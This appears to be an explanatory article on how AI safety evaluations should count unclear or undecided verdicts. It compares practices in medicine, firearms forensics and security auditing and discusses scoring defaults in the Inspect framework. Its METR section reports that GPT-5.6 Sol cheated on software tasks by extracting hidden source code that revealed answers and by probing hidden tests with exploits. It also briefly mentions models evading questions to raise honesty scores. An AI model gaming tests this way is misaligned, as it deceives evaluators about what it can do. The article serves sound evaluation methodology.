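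If a system refuses most harmful requests, its decided cases are mostly easy passes, and the unclear cases will tend to fail more often than the decided ones. Excluding the unclear cases then makes the system look safer than it is. The bias reverses when most attacks succeed. For example, with 800 failures, 60 passes and 90 unclear cases, exclusion gives a failure rate of 93.0%, but if 40% of the unclear cases are failures, the true rate is 88.0%.

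The phone-agent benchmark by Chen and colleagues allows a rough check, because a program decided the easy runs and a language model judged those it couldn't settle. The rates below are arithmetic from the published labels, and they leave out runs that never reached the planted content:

| Agent | Attack success, runs the program decided | Attack success, runs it could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 40 of 93 (43.0%) | 17 of 27 (63.0%) |
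| Gemini-3-Pro | 76 of 115 (66.1%) | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |

If Chen and colleagues had dropped the undecided runs, Claude-Sonnet-4.5's attack success rate would have been 43.0% instead of 47.5%. The evidence is weak, since the samples are small and Gemini's difference could easily be chance. It also depends on counting partial attacks as failures by the agent. The program had already found that no attack in the undecided runs fully succeeded. If only full success counted, the agents' failure rate in those runs would be zero, and excluding them would make both agents look worse. A tester therefore can't assume that exclusion always biases results in the same direction.

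### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an evaluation in which excluding disputed runs greatly changed the result (METR, 2026). It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

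| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the last figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

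METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the success rate at different task lengths and finding where it crosses 50%. For a capable model, that point depends largely on the long tasks. But every run on several informative long tasks involved cheating, so discarding the cheating runs left no data for those tasks. METR then had to extend the curve from shorter tasks, and a slight change in its slope moved the crossing point a long way. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

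According to Transformer, the tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day, so an estimate of 71 hours is well beyond the longest task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks estimated to take people far longer. These longer tasks improve the estimate only if the model attempts enough of them honestly.

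METR had identified the cheating runs as cheating and had a rule for scoring them, so they were not unclear. But it couldn't observe whether the model would have solved the same tasks honestly, and each of the three treatments relies on a different assumption about that. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model never would have, counting them as successes assumes that it always would have, and discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as in its honest runs on tasks of similar length. The last assumption is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, in which case 71 hours is too high.

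METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to settle this, because a second reader of the logs couldn't. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

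### Adjudicating a random sample

With ordinary unclear cases, the tester can often find out what they hide. The simplest way is to pick some of them at random and have careful reviewers judge them. Suppose the tester draws 30 of Model A's 90 unclear cases, and 12 prove to be failures. The estimate of *q* is 12/30, or 40%, and the estimated failure rate is

(60 + 0.4 × 90) / 950 = 96 / 950 ≈ 10.1%.

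The standard error takes three steps:

1. For a share of 40% in a sample of 30, the usual formula gives √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 8.9 percentage points.
2. The reviewers have already seen a third of the 90 cases, so only the other 60 are uncertain. Multiplying by √(60/89) reduces the error to 7.3 points.
3. The unclear cases are 90 of 950, so the error in the overall rate is 7.3 × 90/950 ≈ 0.7 points.

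The 95% range for these 950 cases is therefore about 8.7% to 11.5%, compared with bounds of 6.3% and 15.8% before adjudication. Excluding the unclear cases gives 7.0%, which is now outside the range, so 30 reviews are enough to reject that figure in this example. Reviewing 60 cases instead of 30 would halve the standard error. To make a claim about future cases of the same kind, the tester also has to include the sampling error of the 950 cases, which raises the standard error to about 1.2 points.

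The sample has to be random. If reviewers start with the shortest responses, or give up on the hard ones, they learn only about the easy cases. A tester who expects different kinds of unclear case to fail at different rates can sample each kind separately and weight the results by how many cases of each kind there are. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and AI agents working together, includes an audit design for its language-model judge that a tester could copy. A sample is drawn from each category, two people label each item independently, and a third settles their disagreements.

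If the adjudicator is a language model, each case needs a fresh conversation. In Temkit's experiment, earlier verdicts had about twice as much effect on items the model was already unsure about as on items it always answered the same way. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Unclear cases are mostly items that are easy to sway, so processing a batch of them in one long conversation is especially risky.

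Reviewing a sample is also much safer than assuming disputes divide evenly. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-6 with JEV, a cheaper judge that returns only a decision and its probabilities. Human adjudicators reviewed 69 items on which the two disagreed, and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. Crediting each judge with half of the disputed items would have been far off.

### Finding the tipping point

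A tester who can't review any cases can still calculate how bad the unclear ones would have to be to change the conclusion. Medical researchers call this a tipping-point analysis. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes its use in two trials, evoke and evoke+, where researchers assumed progressively worse results for patients with missing data to see when the main finding would change.

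Model B had 80 failures and 20 unclear cases among the same number of applicable cases as Model A. If unclear cases fail equally often in both models, they have the same number of failures when

60 + 90q = 80 + 20q,

which gives q = 20/70, or 28.6%. Above that share, A has more failures than B. The tester can then ask whether 28.6% is plausible. The adjudicated sample put A's share at 40%, above the tipping point by about one and a half standard errors, so A probably has more failures, but this isn't certain.

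The assumption of equal shares may be wrong, particularly if the two models' responses are unclear for different reasons. Researchers therefore varied the assumptions for each group separately in the Alzheimer's analyses. If 40% of A's unclear cases are failures, A has 96 failures in total. B would then need more than 16 failures among its 20 unclear cases to have more failures than A. A tester who doubts that B's share could exceed 80% can rank the models on these cases without reviewing any of B's unclear ones.

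A conclusion about future cases is harder to reach. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* gives a simulated medical example in which a treatment's estimated benefit lost statistical significance when patients with missing data in the treatment group were assumed to do 4.7 points worse than predicted, and disappeared at 7.2 points. For Models A and B, the usual 95% test finds a significant difference only if more than about 67% of each model's unclear cases are failures. At any lower share, including zero, 950 cases per model are too few to show which model would do better in the next test.

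### Weighting and imputation

A tester can also use recorded features to predict the missing verdicts. Suppose Model A's 950 cases consist of plain requests and encoded ones:

| | Plain | Encoded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| Pass | 624 | 176 | 800 |
| Unclear | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| **Failure rate among decided cases** | 2.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |

Encoded requests are 32% of the applicable cases but only 26% of the decided ones, so exclusion gives them too little weight. To correct this, the tester multiplies each group's failure rate by its full size:

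(2.5% × 650 + 20% × 300) / 950 ≈ 8.0%.

The calculation assumes that verdicts are missing at random, so that unclear encoded requests fail as often as decided encoded ones, and that the same holds for plain requests. It also needs some decided cases in every group. Weighting by task would not have corrected for the runs METR discarded, because several long tasks had no runs left.

Multiple imputation makes the same assumption but can handle many features at once, such as the language of the prompt, the length of the response and the first judge's confidence. The tester proceeds as follows:

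1. Fit a model to the decided cases that predicts the probability of failure from the recorded features.
2. Give each unclear case a pass or a fail at random, using its predicted probability.
3. Calculate the failure rate of the completed data.
4. Repeat this many times, varying the fitted model each time to reflect its own uncertainty.
5. Average the rates, and add the variation between repetitions to the ordinary sampling error.

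The random draws matter because giving every unclear case its most likely verdict would turn all 90 into passes, since neither group's failure rate is above 50%. The estimated failure rate would then be 6.3%, the lower bound. Filling each gap with a single value can also make confidence intervals too narrow, because the software treats guesses as observations. *Missing Data in Clinical Research* (Austin, White and colleagues, 2021) warns of this problem when missing values are replaced with the average.

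*Recovery of information from multiple imputation*, a simulation study, found that imputation can do more harm than exclusion when many values are missing and the imputation model fits badly. It recommends also running a complete-case analysis, because a large difference between the two results suggests that at least one is wrong.

The assumption behind both methods may be wrong as well. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, deal with this by letting the analyst vary it. For each group, the analyst chooses how much higher the odds of the outcome are when it is missing than when it is observed. Applied to Model A, the method gives:

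| Odds of failure in unclear cases, relative to decided cases of the same type | Estimated failures among the 90 | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same (missing at random) | 16 | 8.0% |
| Twice as high | 27 | 9.2% |
| Five times as high | 46 | 11.1% |

Jackson and colleagues developed the method for trials of stop-smoking treatments, where researchers often lose contact with participants. They describe one team that telephoned people who had missed appointments and found that all of them had resumed smoking.

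In AI testing, adjudication can check the assumption behind weighting. In the example, weighting predicts that 18% of the unclear cases are failures, but reviewers found that 40% of the unclear cases they sampled were failures, which means the odds of failure were about three times as high as in decided cases of the same type. The features used for weighting therefore explain only part of the difference in failure rates between unclear and decided cases, and the tester should prefer the adjudicated estimate of 10.1% to the weighted estimate of 8.0%.

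### When adjudicators disagree

All of this treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct, but reviewers disagree too. In Temkit, five annotators sorted 63 items into clearly good, ambiguous and clearly bad, and all five agreed on only 41% of them. They agreed least about whether code was ready for use. The annotators were rating how clear the items were, so their disagreement is only a rough guide to how often people would disagree about a pass or fail.

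Adjudicators who agree on easy cases may still disagree on unclear ones. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) examined tests in which language models look for security flaws in code. Three other models judged what each analysis had concluded. When an analysis ended with an explicit verdict, the judges typically matched it in 97% to almost 100% of cases. About 5,200 analyses had no explicit verdict at the end, and the share read as "vulnerable" ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the judge. If adjudicators of Model A's unclear cases differed by as much, the overall failure rate would move by about 1.2 percentage points. That difference is worth reporting, though it is much smaller than the 9.5 points between the original bounds.

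Some cases have no settled answer, because the criterion allows more than one reasonable label or the evidence no longer exists. Adjudicators should therefore be able to answer "unclear" as well. Suppose that of the 30 sampled cases, 12 fail, 12 pass and 6 remain unclear. The share of failures in the sample is then between 12/30 and 18/30, and the overall rate is between

(60 + 0.4 × 90) / 950 = 10.1% and (60 + 0.6 × 90) / 950 = 12.0%,

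before allowing for sampling error. The sample also suggests that about 18 of the 90 cases, or 1.9% of all applicable cases, would remain unclear after careful review. The tester can publish that share with the range.

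## How medicine, forensic science and security auditing count inconclusive results

Medical researchers, firearms examiners and security auditors had to decide how to count inconclusive results long before anyone tested chatbots. Their rules differ, partly because a wrong answer has different consequences in each field.

### A third row for inconclusive results

Medical researchers judge a diagnostic test by comparing it with a more reliable one, the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Researchers usually calculate both from a table with only two rows, positive and negative, so there is no row for inconclusive results such as a blurred scan or a borderline blood test.

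In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, a 2013 BMJ guide, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues recommend adding a third row to the table for some inconclusive results. They call a result invalid if the test did not work properly, as when bacteria contaminate a urine sample. A result is valid but inconclusive if the test worked and the answer lies between positive and negative. Repeating the test should then give the same answer, apart from random variation. In one blood test for heart failure, a level below 167 ng/L is negative, one above 462 ng/L is positive, and anything between is inconclusive. The guide recommends including only valid results in the table and reporting invalid ones separately, with their causes.

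This distinction resembles the one between unclear cases and errors in AI testing. A case that is unclear because the log is incomplete would be invalid by this definition, while one that is borderline under the criterion would be valid.

The guide's main example is a CT scan for bladder cancer:

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
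| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The counts allow four treatments of the 111 inconclusive scans. Shinkins and colleagues work through the first two, and the others follow by arithmetic:

| Inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positives who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 94.2% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Counted as positive | 94.6% | 83.0% | 57.9% |
| Counted as negative | 87.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
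| Counted as wrong either way | 87.8% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

Shinkins and colleagues object to excluding inconclusive results because doing so makes the scan look nearly perfect. They recommend counting these results in a way that matches how doctors will use the test. If the scan replaced the usual first examination, patients with inconclusive results would need a further examination, just like patients with positive results, so inconclusive results should count as positive. By the same reasoning, a company that blocks every response its automated judge can't clear should count that judge's unclear verdicts as "unsafe" when it measures the judge's accuracy.

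In an AI test, the judge corresponds to the scan and the response to the patient, so the published failure rate corresponds to the share of patients whom the scan labels as having cancer. That share depends on how inconclusive scans are counted. Of the 747 patients, 148 (19.8%) had cancer. The scan's share is 20.6% (131/636) if inconclusive scans are excluded, 32.4% if they are counted as positive, and 17.5% if they are counted as negative.

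The rule that makes the scan look best therefore also gives the estimate closest to the true share of patients with cancer. This is partly luck, because two errors offset each other, which a tester can't rely on. Cancer was more common among patients with a definite result, which raised the estimate, but the scan missed more cancers than it wrongly reported, which lowered it.

### Intention to diagnose

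The last row of the table follows the "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient doesn't. The name echoes "intention to treat" in drug trials, where researchers analyse everyone they assigned to a treatment, including people who stopped taking it.

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, applied this to CT scans that look for narrowed arteries in the heart. The first author's dissertation, Schütz (2013), *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, gives the main results. Of 120 eligible studies, 26 (2,298 patients) let the researchers calculate both kinds of table. Sensitivity fell from 98.2% in the two-row analysis to 92.7% under intention to diagnose. A positive scan multiplied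 the odds of disease by 9.1 in the first analysis and by 4.4 in the second.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed the same 26 studies with a slightly different statistical model and published the accuracy under each treatment:

| Scans that doctors could not evaluate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
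|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Schuetz and colleagues consider the last row more realistic. Ma and colleagues disagree. They simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%, in which a tenth of the results were missing at random. Excluding the missing results gave almost unbiased estimates, while intention to diagnose underestimated both measures by about 12%. Some shortfall is unavoidable under this rule, since even a perfect test would score only 90% if a tenth of its results were missing.

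The simulation can't show that excluding unreadable scans is right in practice, because it assumes they would have been as accurate as readable scans from patients with the same disease status. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, notes that unreadable images are especially common where the vessels have calcified. If calcium also makes readable images easier to misread, exclusion removes the scans most likely to have been wrong. The review recommends the third row and intention to diagnose.

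Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. If the assumption holds, excluding unreadable scans gives an estimate of how accurate a scan is when doctors can read it. Intention to diagnose measures how often ordering a scan produces a correct answer. It still penalizes an unreadable scan as much as a wrong diagnosis, although a patient with an unreadable scan will probably get another test and a misdiagnosed patient may not. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis, used intention to diagnose and called it a worst-case scenario.

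AI testers can use intention to diagnose to grade a judge, but not to calculate a system's failure rate, because the rule requires the true answer for every inconclusive case. Testers have the true answers for responses that people have already labelled, and could count each "unclear" there as a mistake by the judge. For the rest of the test, nobody knows the true answers. If testers did know them, they wouldn't need the rule, because they could include the unclear cases in the failure rate with their correct labels.

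Scoring the judge harshly is also different from being cautious about the system. In the bladder-cancer example, intention to diagnose would label 232 of 747 patients (31.1%) as having cancer. Counting every inconclusive scan as positive would label 242, because intention to diagnose puts the ten patients who had cancer but inconclusive scans in the "no cancer" group.

### What STARD requires

STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, first published in 2003. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the current version, which has 30 items. Item 15 requires researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results, and item 16 how they handled missing data. Item 19 requires a diagram showing what happened to the participants, and item 23 a table of the test's results against those of the reference standard.

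STARD leaves researchers to choose how to count indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's guidance on item 15, *15. Indeterminate results*, lists several methods, including counting them all as wrong (the worst case) or all as right (the best case). It also encourages researchers to report how often indeterminate results occurred and why. The frequency matters in itself because a test that often gives no answer is less useful, and for some tests as many as 40% of results have been indeterminate.

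Researchers don't always follow reporting checklists. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews, published between 2005 and 2011, that had checked 1,156 studies against the original STARD checklist. Only 400 of the studies (35%) reported inconclusive results adequately. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across the reviews, so the reviewers may have interpreted the requirement differently. The survey predates the 2015 version of STARD, so it can't show whether reporting has improved since.

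AI testers could adopt most of these items unchanged, but the table in item 23 needs a reference standard. Without careful human labels, a tester can report how many cases were unclear, but not how many of those were harmful.

### Missing participants as smokers

In stop-smoking trials, a convention called the Russell Standard requires researchers to count participants they lose touch with as smokers. Jackson and colleagues estimate informally that about 80% of trial reports do so.

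One argument for the rule is that people who quit are keen to tell their treatment provider, while those who didn't are embarrassed. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, a study of an internet-based trial, cites this argument but describes the direct evidence for it as weak, because it comes from a study that took place in a hospital and had only fifty participants with missing outcomes.

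Jackson and colleagues describe another defence, which defines the outcome as "smoking or missing". The researcher then assumes nothing about the missing people, but the result is of little clinical interest, because quitting improves health whether or not the person reports it. An AI tester could likewise publish the share of responses "not shown to be safe". This figure would be accurate, but readers would probably mistake it for the share that were unsafe.

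The fewer people reply, the more the rule lowers the reported quit rate. *Interpreting the Outcomes of Automated Internet-Based Randomized Trials* gives the example of a treatment with a true quit rate of 20%. The reported rate would be 20% if everyone replied, 14% if 70% did and 8% if 40% did. Trials typically find quit rates of 14–22% for a nicotine patch and 4–8% for a placebo patch, so the same treatment could look like either.

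Supporters of the rule can reply that the comparison between groups is what matters. *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, a Cochrane review, finds that the rule makes little difference to the odds ratio, the usual measure of a treatment's effect, unless dropout rates differ substantially between the groups. But dropout rates often could differ, and *Factors associated with study attrition in a pilot randomised controlled trial* warns that the rule can favour the treatment if more people drop out of the control group.

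Suppose a stop-smoking treatment has no effect and 20% of each group quit. If 90% of the treated group and 60% of the control group reply, and quitters and smokers are equally likely to reply within each group, counting everyone who doesn't reply as a smoker gives quit rates of 18% and 12%, so the treatment appears to raise the quit rate by half.

Equal response rates don't rule out bias either. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 quit and 700 reply. If all 200 quitters in the treated group reply but only 140 in the control group do, counting everyone who doesn't reply as not having quit gives quit rates of 20% and 14%, although the true rate is 20% in both groups. This rule is safe only if the treatment doesn't affect who chooses to report success.

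The internet trial shows how much can be missing in practice. The quit rates are arithmetic from the counts in *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*:

| | Tailored advice | Generic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | 80 | 82 |
| Still smoking | 271 | 289 |
| Missing | 526 | 510 |
| **Quit rate if missing people smoke** | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| **Quit rate among people who replied** | 22.8% | 22.1% |

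The choice of rule more than doubles the quit rate but hardly affects the comparison between the groups. The groups change order, but the difference between them is far too small to be meaningful under either rule.

The same bias could arise when testing a defence for an AI agent. Suppose the defence makes the agent log a reason for each refusal. Judges will then leave fewer cases unclear. If unclear cases count as failures, the failure rate will fall even if the agent obeys as many attacks as before.

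The psychological argument mostly doesn't apply to AI evaluations. A person who still smokes knows it and may choose not to reply, but when a judge is unsure about a chatbot's answer, the cause is usually the criterion or the evidence. An agent that hides its own breaches would be an exception, so counting its missing logs as failures would be easier to defend.

For serious adverse events, the Cochrane reviewers planned a different rule. They intended to leave missing people out of the count, because someone may drop out after suffering such an event and so shouldn't be assumed unharmed. But most trials didn't report how many people had been asked about these events. For those trials, the reviewers used everyone in the trial as the denominator, which gives the same rate as counting the missing people as unharmed.

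### Inconclusive answers in firearms comparison

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. Examiners can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". Researchers disagree about whether "inconclusive" can be a mistake, because examiners choose that answer themselves.

The dispute affects the error rates that courts hear. In a large study from 2014, *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin and colleagues at Ames Laboratory gave 218 examiners sets of cartridge cases whose origin the researchers knew. The examiners gave 2,178 answers about cases from different guns, consisting of 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusives and 22 false identifications. The false-positive rate depends on how the inconclusives count:

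| Inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or at least not errors | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Excluded | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |
| Errors only if the evidence supported a decision | Depends on the 735 | 1.0% to 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues published the first figure. The case for it is that an examiner who isn't sure should say so, and that "inconclusive" doesn't falsely link anyone to a crime. But an examiner who gave that answer every time would have a false-positive rate of zero, much as the do-nothing agent passed the airline tasks it should refuse.

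In its 2016 report on forensic science, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology preferred the error rate that excludes inconclusive results. This is reasonable for a jury that hears an identification and wants to know how often definite answers are wrong, because inconclusive results provide little information about that. However, the rate then covers only the comparisons that examiners felt able to decide.

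The argument for counting every inconclusive result as an error is that each pair of cartridge cases either did or didn't come from the same gun, so "inconclusive" is never the truth about a pair. But some marks are too poor for anyone to decide, and an examiner who says so would get the same score as one who guessed wrong.

Dror and Scurich argue in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science* (2020) that an inconclusive is correct if the marks don't support a decision and an error if they do. They also count a definite answer based on inadequate marks as an error, even if it happens to be right, so their approach would require rechecking the definite answers as well as the 735 inconclusives. It is the most sensible of the four positions in principle, but it needs an independent way to decide what each set of marks can support, because knowing which gun fired the cartridges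 isn't enough to tell.

In *Inconclusives and Error Rates in Forensic Science* (2021), Arkes and Koehler use signal detection theory to argue that inconclusives are neither correct nor incorrect. In this theory, an examiner with three possible answers compares the similarity they see with two thresholds, and anything between them is inconclusive. A cautious examiner sets the thresholds further apart and gives fewer definite answers, both right and wrong. Two equally skilled examiners can therefore have different error rates, for the same reason that two judges with the same view of every response can report different failure rates.

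*Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2020) compared several studies and found large differences between regions with different training and reporting norms. In some regions, examiners answered "inconclusive" much more often when the items came from different guns. The same was true in the Ames study, where 33.7% of different-gun comparisons were inconclusive but only 1.0% (11 of 1,090) of same-gun comparisons were. An inconclusive answer in that study was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different, although a jury would probably take it as neutral. Inconclusive bladder scans were weaker evidence that a patient did not have cancer, since 9.0% of patients with inconclusive scans had it, compared with 19.8% of all patients.

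Examiners who know they are in a study also have a reason to answer "inconclusive" more often, because a false identification would count against them and their profession, while an inconclusive usually carries no penalty. In casework, they may feel pressure to give investigators an answer. Dror and Scurich list this among the common flaws of error-rate studies. *Inconclusives, Errors, and Error Rates in Forensic Firearms Analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) calls inconclusives "potential errors" because they can hide mistakes that the same examiners would make in casework.

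If examiners in casework would have called just 5% of the 735 inconclusives identifications, the Ames study's false-positive rate would rise from 1.0% to about 2.7%. Dorfman and Valliant conclude that existing studies can only bound the error rates, and that the upper bounds are far above the published figures. They recommend getting a direct estimate from either objective measures of similarity or blind tests mixed into ordinary casework.

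*Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science* (Swofford et al., 2024) separates two questions that the dispute tends to mix. Conformance is whether the examiner followed the method, and performance is how well the method distinguishes items with the same source from items with different sources. The paper describes an inconclusive as appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method, rather than correct or incorrect. AI testers could use this distinction to audit judges by checking whether each "unclear" verdict follows the written instruction for using that label.

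The comparison with AI testing fails if a tester applies these error rates to the system, because a firearms study measures the examiner, who corresponds to the judge. If an AI judge answers "unclear" too readily, counting that against the chatbot would make little sense. The forensic argument fits better when the system itself avoids answering, as when models in the MASK honesty test improved their honesty scores by evading a question.

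### Errors and unknowns in security checks

Security auditors use software to check whether a computer's settings follow a list of rules, such as a minimum password length. XCCDF is a format for writing these checklists and recording the results. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, published by NIST, define nine possible results for a rule and specify how each affects the score:

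| Result | Meaning | In the denominator? | Earns credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | The system met the rule | Yes | Yes |
| fail | The system did not meet the rule | Yes | No |
| error | The checking software could not complete the evaluation | Yes | No |
| unknown | The testing tool had a problem, such as output it could not interpret | Yes | No |
| fixed | The system failed, but a tool or auditor then corrected it | Yes | Yes |
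| notapplicable | The rule did not apply to this system | No | – |
| notchecked | The software did not evaluate the rule, for instance because it does not support the check | No | – |
| informational | The check only collected information | No | – |
| notselected | The rule was not part of this checklist run | No | – |

All four scoring models in the specification use this division. The default model calculates a weighted average within each group of rules and then across groups. The flat model adds up the weights of the rules that passed, and an unweighted version treats all rules with a nonzero weight equally. The absolute model gives 1 if every applicable rule passes and 0 otherwise, so a single "error" makes the score 0.

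An "error" or "unknown" therefore lowers the score exactly as much as a "fail". Suppose a checklist has 200 rules of equal weight, of which 150 pass, 10 fail, 20 end in an error and 20 don't apply. The system earns 150 of 180 possible points, or 83.3%. Excluding the errors too would give 150 of 160, or 93.8%.

This is a cautious rule for a security audit, whose purpose is to show that a system complies. It also gives the system's owner a reason to fix whatever made the result inconclusive. For example, the specification describes a tool that lacks the privileges to gather the necessary information. The auditor can grant those privileges and run the check again.

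However, if the tool doesn't support those 20 checks, the result is "notchecked" and the score rises to 93.8%, even though the auditor knows just as little about the 20 settings. A tool that supports few checks could therefore report a high score for a system it has barely examined. AI testers who leave untested cases out of their scores face the same problem.

Exclusions also affect how much the remaining rules count. In the default model, if a group has two equally weighted rules and one doesn't apply, the other determines the whole group's score. Waltermire and colleagues warn that under the flat model, scores for different systems may not be directly comparable because the maximum score can vary. Comparing the phone agents raised a similar problem because each reached a different set of tasks.

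XCCDF requires an auditor who overrides a result to record the old result, the new one, the reason, the time and who authorised the change. In the specification's example, the software marked a rule as failed because the system used a stricter setting than the check expected. The auditor changed the result to "pass", and the original result stayed on file. Adjudicators of AI tests could keep the same record for every unclear case they settle.

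The scoring rule itself is harder to apply to AI tests. An auditor with the right access can usually read a computer's password setting, but an AI judge may remain unsure about a response however often the tester reruns the judge, so counting the case as a failure doesn't push anyone to find the answer. Crediting "fixed" results would also be a mistake in most AI tests. A corrected setting stays corrected until someone changes it, but a chatbot that gives a harmless answer on its second attempt has still given a harmful one on its first.

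## What evaluation software does by default

The XCCDF specification states openly how each rule's result is counted. In AI testing, the counting method is more often a default setting in the software that runs the test. A tester writes the cases and the judge's instructions, runs the test and sees a percentage. The software has already applied its default to the cases with neither a pass nor a fail, so two frameworks can report different rates for the same results.

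### What enters Inspect's denominator

Inspect is the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute. The part of it that marks a case is called a scorer, which may be a few lines of code or may call another language model as grader. UK AISI explains the arithmetic with four cases:

| Case | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's answer was correct | 1 | Yes |
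| 2 | The model's answer was incorrect | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | The scoring code hit an error | None | No |
| 4 | The grader's verdict was unreadable | NaN ("not a number") | No |

Accuracy is therefore 1/2, or 0.5. Inspect records this alongside counts of two scored cases and one unscored case. Neither count includes the error, so a user has to look at the record of case 3 to find it.

By default, Inspect aborts the whole run at the first error, so the 0.5 appears only if the tester has changed a setting. This default is cautious, but annoying when a run takes all night. The tester can allow a certain number of errors or set Inspect to continue regardless, and Inspect then excludes the errors from the denominator.

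Another setting, score_on_error, applies when a run fails before scoring starts, for instance because an agent's container crashed halfway through a task. Inspect then scores whatever the agent had done so far. If case 3 had failed this way and its partial result was incorrect, it would be counted in the denominator and accuracy would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. In a safety test, the setting could instead inflate the score, because an agent that crashes before it reaches the hostile email has done nothing wrong yet, so its partial run may count as a pass.

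Retries can hide excluded answers. If the grader's provider returns an error, Inspect can rerun the whole case, including the response of the model under test. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, whatever the request, and the grader's provider blocks half of the harmful answers with an error. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 harmful and 800 harmless ones get a verdict, so leaving out the errors gives a failure rate of 100/900, or 11.1%. If Inspect instead retries each case until it gets a verdict, the expected rate is also 11.1%, because new answers have replaced the harmful ones that triggered errors. But all 1,000 cases now have a verdict, so coverage looks complete.

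### Whose output failed

Inspect marks unreadable output as incorrect if the model under test produced it and as unscored if the grader did, and each score can carry a reason code that identifies the culprit:

| Reason code | Whose failure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| invalid_response_format | Model under test | The output ignored the requested format or was unreadable |
| refusal | Model under test | The scorer detected a refusal |
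| no_response | Model under test | The model returned nothing |
| grader_failed | Grader | The grader gave no usable verdict |
| scoring_failed | Scorer | The scorer could not produce a result for some other reason |

The codes are reliable only if the tester has set up the scorer correctly. If the task specifies one answer format and the extraction rule looks for another, the scorer marks every answer incorrect, and the code attributes the failure to the model.

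None of the five codes means "unclear", and the two obvious ways of adding that verdict both misrecord it. If the scorer accepts only the grades for correct and incorrect, a grader that answers "unclear" gets the code grader_failed, the same code as a grader that writes nonsense. If the tester allows "unclear" as a grade, Inspect counts it as zero by default. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* explains that any text label the converter doesn't recognise, even "pass", becomes 0.0 before Inspect calculates the metrics.

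A zero counts an unclear case as either a failure or a pass, depending on which result the tester scored as 1. Model A, the invented model, has 60 failures, 800 passes and 90 unclear cases. If 1 stands for a safe response, the average is 800/950, which implies a failure rate of 15.8%, the upper bound. If 1 stands for a successful attack, the average is 60/950, which gives a failure rate of 6.3%, the lower bound.

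The tester can avoid this by returning an unscored result with a reason such as "unclear", since the reason field accepts any text. Inspect then excludes the case from the score and, in a run without repeats, counts it as unscored.

### How labels disappear

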